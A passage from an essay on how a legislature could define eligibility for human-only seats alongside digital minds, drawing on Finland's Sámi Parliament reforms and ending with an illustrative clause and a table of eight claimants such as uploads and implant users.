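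The new test has critics on both sides. The Saami Council thinks a great-grandparent's language does not prove a living connection to the culture. Paavo Riihitammela, whom the court enrolled in 2024, said that dropping the old registers would discriminate against thousands of Sámi. A language test is also hard on families who stopped speaking Sámi because schools discouraged it. *Anni Koivisto luopuu saamelaiskäräjien jäsenyydestään* (Katermaa, August 2026) reported that Riihitammela was taking over the seat of a member who had stepped down.

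### Control of membership and the right to a hearing

A group that can't control its own membership may lose its institutions to outsiders. Yuval Shany, who chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, said that Indigenous peoples must be able to define who belongs, while states may oversee the procedure with care, according to Digital Journal. But the group's officials are not impartial about people who might vote them out. In Finland, nearly 70 people who had won in the highest administrative court still could not vote in 2023.

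The two claims conflict less if one body writes the criteria and another applies them. Under Finland's reform, the Sámi Parliament agreed to the criteria, an independent board applies them, and the court has a smaller role. International IDEA's *Sámi Parliament welcomes long-awaited reforms* (2025) even describes the Sámi Parliament as having set the criteria. A person the Parliament rejects can now put their case to people who do not depend on Sámi votes.

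Human seats could use the same division, but humans would have a weaker claim than the Sámi to write the criteria alone. The Sámi are a small people whose languages the majority once suppressed, while humans would hold nearly all the power when digital minds first asked for a share.

An "overall consideration" would be far more dangerous for a human roll than it was in Finland. Ana's upload could prove a lifelong devotion to humanity, but so could a million digital minds if a company designed them to feel it. The criteria should therefore be a closed list that no court may waive. As in the Finnish reform, the human roll should decide only who may vote and stand for the seats, so that a rejected claimant keeps every other right.

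### A commission, a court or a mixed panel

An electoral commission could decide fastest, because it would already keep the human roll, could employ doctors and device inspectors, and could finish before the ballot. But whoever appoints the commission could influence its decisions. If the whole legislature appointed it, a digital majority could choose the people who decide who is human. If the seat-holders appointed it, they could control who was allowed to challenge them. Appointment by a judicial appointments body would be safer than either.

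Courts give reasons in public and are used to protecting unpopular people from majorities. But they can be slow, as Navneet Rana's case in India showed, and they can replace the legislature's test with their own, as Finland's highest administrative court did. Courts are better at checking whether a decision was lawful and fair than at making hundreds of decisions when an election is a month away.

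A mixed panel would give digital minds more reason to accept the result, but with equal numbers on each side it could tie on the cases it was set up to settle. Bosnia and Herzegovina's Constitutional Court avoids ties between ethnic blocs by taking three of its nine judges from abroad, but there is no third kind of mind to break a tie between humans and digital minds. Filling the panel would also require someone to decide who counted as human, since a claimant like Ana's upload could reasonably apply for either half.

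The best arrangement is for the commission to decide first and an independent tribunal to hear appeals. A court should step in only if the tribunal has misread the law or treated someone unfairly. The chamber should have no part in deciding who is human. A mixed panel would be more useful for reviewing the definition every few years, because it could publish both sides' views without having to break a tie.

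### When the experts do not converge

Scientists may not be able to settle the hardest cases for whoever decides them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that experts disagree even about what consciousness depends on. In a survey cited by *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about two-thirds of attendees at a consciousness conference thought that present or future machines could be conscious. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a later survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 were 25–30%. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that we should not expect agreement. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* predicts that engineers will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

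*From cacophony to hierarchy* proposes a Bayesian method that combines the competing theories with the evidence to estimate how likely a system is to be conscious. This would make the disagreement more orderly, but a legislature would still have to choose how high a probability to require. Letting experts vote would not help much either. If nine experts split five to four on Ana's upload, replacing one could reverse the result, so whoever chose the panel would in effect decide the case.

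Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, published by Google DeepMind, assume that disagreement about consciousness could be deep and hard to resolve. They want societies to keep deliberating, in the hope of finding an "overlapping consensus", a policy that people accept despite that disagreement. If that fails, people may still reach a compromise that gives every side something.

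Voters can agree most easily when the purpose of the seats does not depend on the disputed question. Suppose one voter thinks the upload is Ana, another thinks it is conscious but a new person, and a third thinks it feels nothing. All three can accept that it does not breathe, so they could agree to exclude it from seats that protect bodily needs. They could not agree in this way about seats meant to keep a bargain, because eligibility for those depends on whether the upload is Ana. A compromise might let it vote but not stand for election.

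Bales and Gabriel admit that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, but elections have set dates, so the law needs a default for undecided claims. Officials could let a disputed voter cast a provisional ballot, kept apart and counted only if the claim succeeded. Finland's old act had a simpler safeguard that let a person vote if they produced a court order before the count. Neither works for candidates, because provisionally electing one person keeps another out of the seat. A candidate whose claim is still undecided when nominations close should have to wait for the next election.

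### Review dates, sitting members and amendments

A definition written before the first upload exists will probably need changing. India's constitution originally reserved seats for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes for ten years, and parliament has extended the reservation seven times, now until 2030. At the last renewal it let two seats for Anglo-Indians, a much smaller community, lapse. Automatic expiry is therefore a risk for any group that can't win a renewal vote. A human-only chamber should instead have a compulsory review of its definition, which stays in force unless somebody changes it.

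If the whole legislature could amend the definition of "human" by itself, a digital majority could declare itself human. If the seat-holders had to agree, they could shut out rivals indefinitely. Requiring the consent of voters on the human roll avoids both problems, though it leaves the decision about uploads to people who are not uploads. Digital minds should therefore sit on the panel that reviews the definition, and the panel's proposals should go to a vote even if the seat-holders dislike them.

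Changing a definition can be very slow when two sides must agree. Finland set up its first working group on the Sámi act in 2012. The government withdrew a bill in 2015 because the national parliament would not accept the new definition, although the Sámi Parliament did. In 2022 the Sámi Parliament approved another version by 15 votes to 3, which became law only in 2025. For more than a decade, the right to vote in Sámi Parliament elections depended on a rule which that parliament had never accepted. But if Sámi consent had not been needed, the national majority could have imposed a definition that suited it.

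Human voters might also want to narrow the definition, for example to exclude people with implants. No amendment should remove anyone already on the roll, because otherwise a majority could pick its own electorate. Members also need protection during a dispute about them. After the Finnish court annulled the 2023 Sámi election, it let the winners keep their seats until the repeat election, according to The Barents Observer. A similar rule would have let Powell's district keep its representative.

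Letting a disputed member stay creates a smaller problem, which is that their vote might decide something important. If the chamber agrees to give up a human protection by two votes more than it needed while three members' eligibility is in doubt, the measure should wait until the tribunal has ruled. For ordinary votes, it is better to let the result stand even if a member later turns out to be ineligible.

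### An illustrative clause

The following text is only an illustration, for a country whose human seats exist mainly to protect bodily needs and have power only over matters such as food, air, medicine and reproduction.

1. Purpose. The human seats protect people who depend on a living human body. Officials and courts must interpret this clause accordingly, but may not waive its conditions or add to them.
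2. Seat-holders. Only a living adult member of the species *Homo sapiens* who is on the human roll may hold a human seat, substitute for a seat-holder or cast a seat-holder's vote. Gene editing and gestation outside a womb do not affect membership of the species.
3. Electors. Only adults on the human roll may vote for human seats. The electoral commission must enrol every human citizen at birth or when they become a citizen. The roll decides who may vote and stand for these seats and nothing else.
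4. Uploads. An upload may not join the human roll, even if another law treats it as the same person as someone who was on it. This does not affect its rights in the rest of the legislature.
5. Implants. Nobody loses a place on the human roll because of a change to their body or brain, and no device makes its user a machine. A seat-holder may not use a device or program that someone else can steer without the seat-holder's consent. The commission must first offer the seat-holder control of it, and may declare the seat vacant only if the seat-holder refuses. If someone else takes control of a seat-holder's body, a substitute sits until the seat-holder recovers.
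6. AI advice. Seat-holders may take advice from AI. They must cast each vote themselves and publish which AI advised them and what it recommended. Any agreement that penalises a seat-holder for how they vote is void. A seat-holder who conceals such an agreement, or takes payment for voting as instructed, loses the seat.
7. Proof. A voter needs only an entry on the roll. Candidates and substitutes must have a medical examination before the ballot. The commission may order further tests only on specific evidence of fraud, and may reject a claimant only if two different kinds of evidence agree. It must inspect any software that a seat-holder relies on when voting.
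8. Appeal. The commission must give written reasons. An independent tribunal must hear any appeal in person and decide it before the ballot. The highest court may then consider whether the tribunal misread the law or acted unfairly. A sitting member stays until the final ruling, which does not undo laws already passed.
9. Review. Every 12 years, a panel of humans and digital minds must review this clause, and voters on the human roll must vote on any change it proposes. An amendment needs their approval and that of the whole legislature. It may not remove anyone from the roll or unseat a member before the next election.

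### Eight claimants

| Claimant | Result | Reason | Under a different purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited adult | May vote and stand | Editing does not affect species membership | Same, unless the seats keep a bargain that covers only people alive when it was made |
| User of a memory implant | May vote and stand | A living human, who must control the implant while in office | Same |
| Person with most of their brain replaced | May vote and stand | On the roll since birth; the same rule on control applies | Seats meant to limit copyable minds might exclude them, though one place per person should be enough |
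| Only upload of a dead legislator | May not vote or stand | No living human body | Changes: a bargain could cover it, and seats meant to limit copying or preserve independent judgement could admit it if nobody can copy or edit it |
| That upload's second copy | May not vote or stand | Same as for the first upload | Changes in part: under a bargain it would get a share of one vote, but no seat of its own |
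| Human body directed by a digital mind | May not sit; the person whose body it is stays on the roll if alive | The digital mind is not on the roll | Same |
| Member who always follows one AI | Keeps the seat | She casts her own votes and can stop following it | Changes: seats meant to preserve independent judgement could forbid her to ask it how to vote |
| Human under contract to a digital-minds party | May stand, but the party can't enforce the contract | She is human, and the penalty for disobeying is void | Changes in part: seats meant to preserve independent judgement could also ban voluntary promises to obey |

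The third and fourth results are the hardest to reconcile. Someone with 90% of their brain replaced may hold a seat, while Ana's upload may not, although both think mainly with circuits. The difference is that the first still has to breathe and eat, which would be a poor reason for treating them differently if the seats had any other purpose.

The clause would also fail someone after surgeons had gradually replaced their whole brain. Since the death of the whole brain usually counts as legal death, a doctor might have to certify an objecting patient dead. The legislature would need to change the legal definition of death before anyone had the final operation, without restoring the claim of a digital mind that had taken over a dead person's body.

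Officials would probably discover the directed body only by inspecting its implants or hearing from somebody who knew the person. A substitute would then sit while the state tried to free the person. If the person's brain had died, the seat would be vacant.

The contract case depends on what the human has agreed to. She may join a party run by digital minds, campaign on its manifesto and vote with it every time, as members of human parties do. The party may also refuse to nominate her again but, like a human party, it may not fine her for voting against a cut to the clean-air budget. She loses the seat if she hides the contract or takes payment for obeying, whatever the contract's purpose.

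A country that reserved the seats to keep a bargain would have to rewrite subsections 1 and 4. Subsection 4 could let one registered upload of each dead person covered by the bargain stand for a seat, and give all of that person's uploads one vote to share. Ana's upload could then stand for her old seat once the commission had registered it, and the second copy could cast half a vote in the election.
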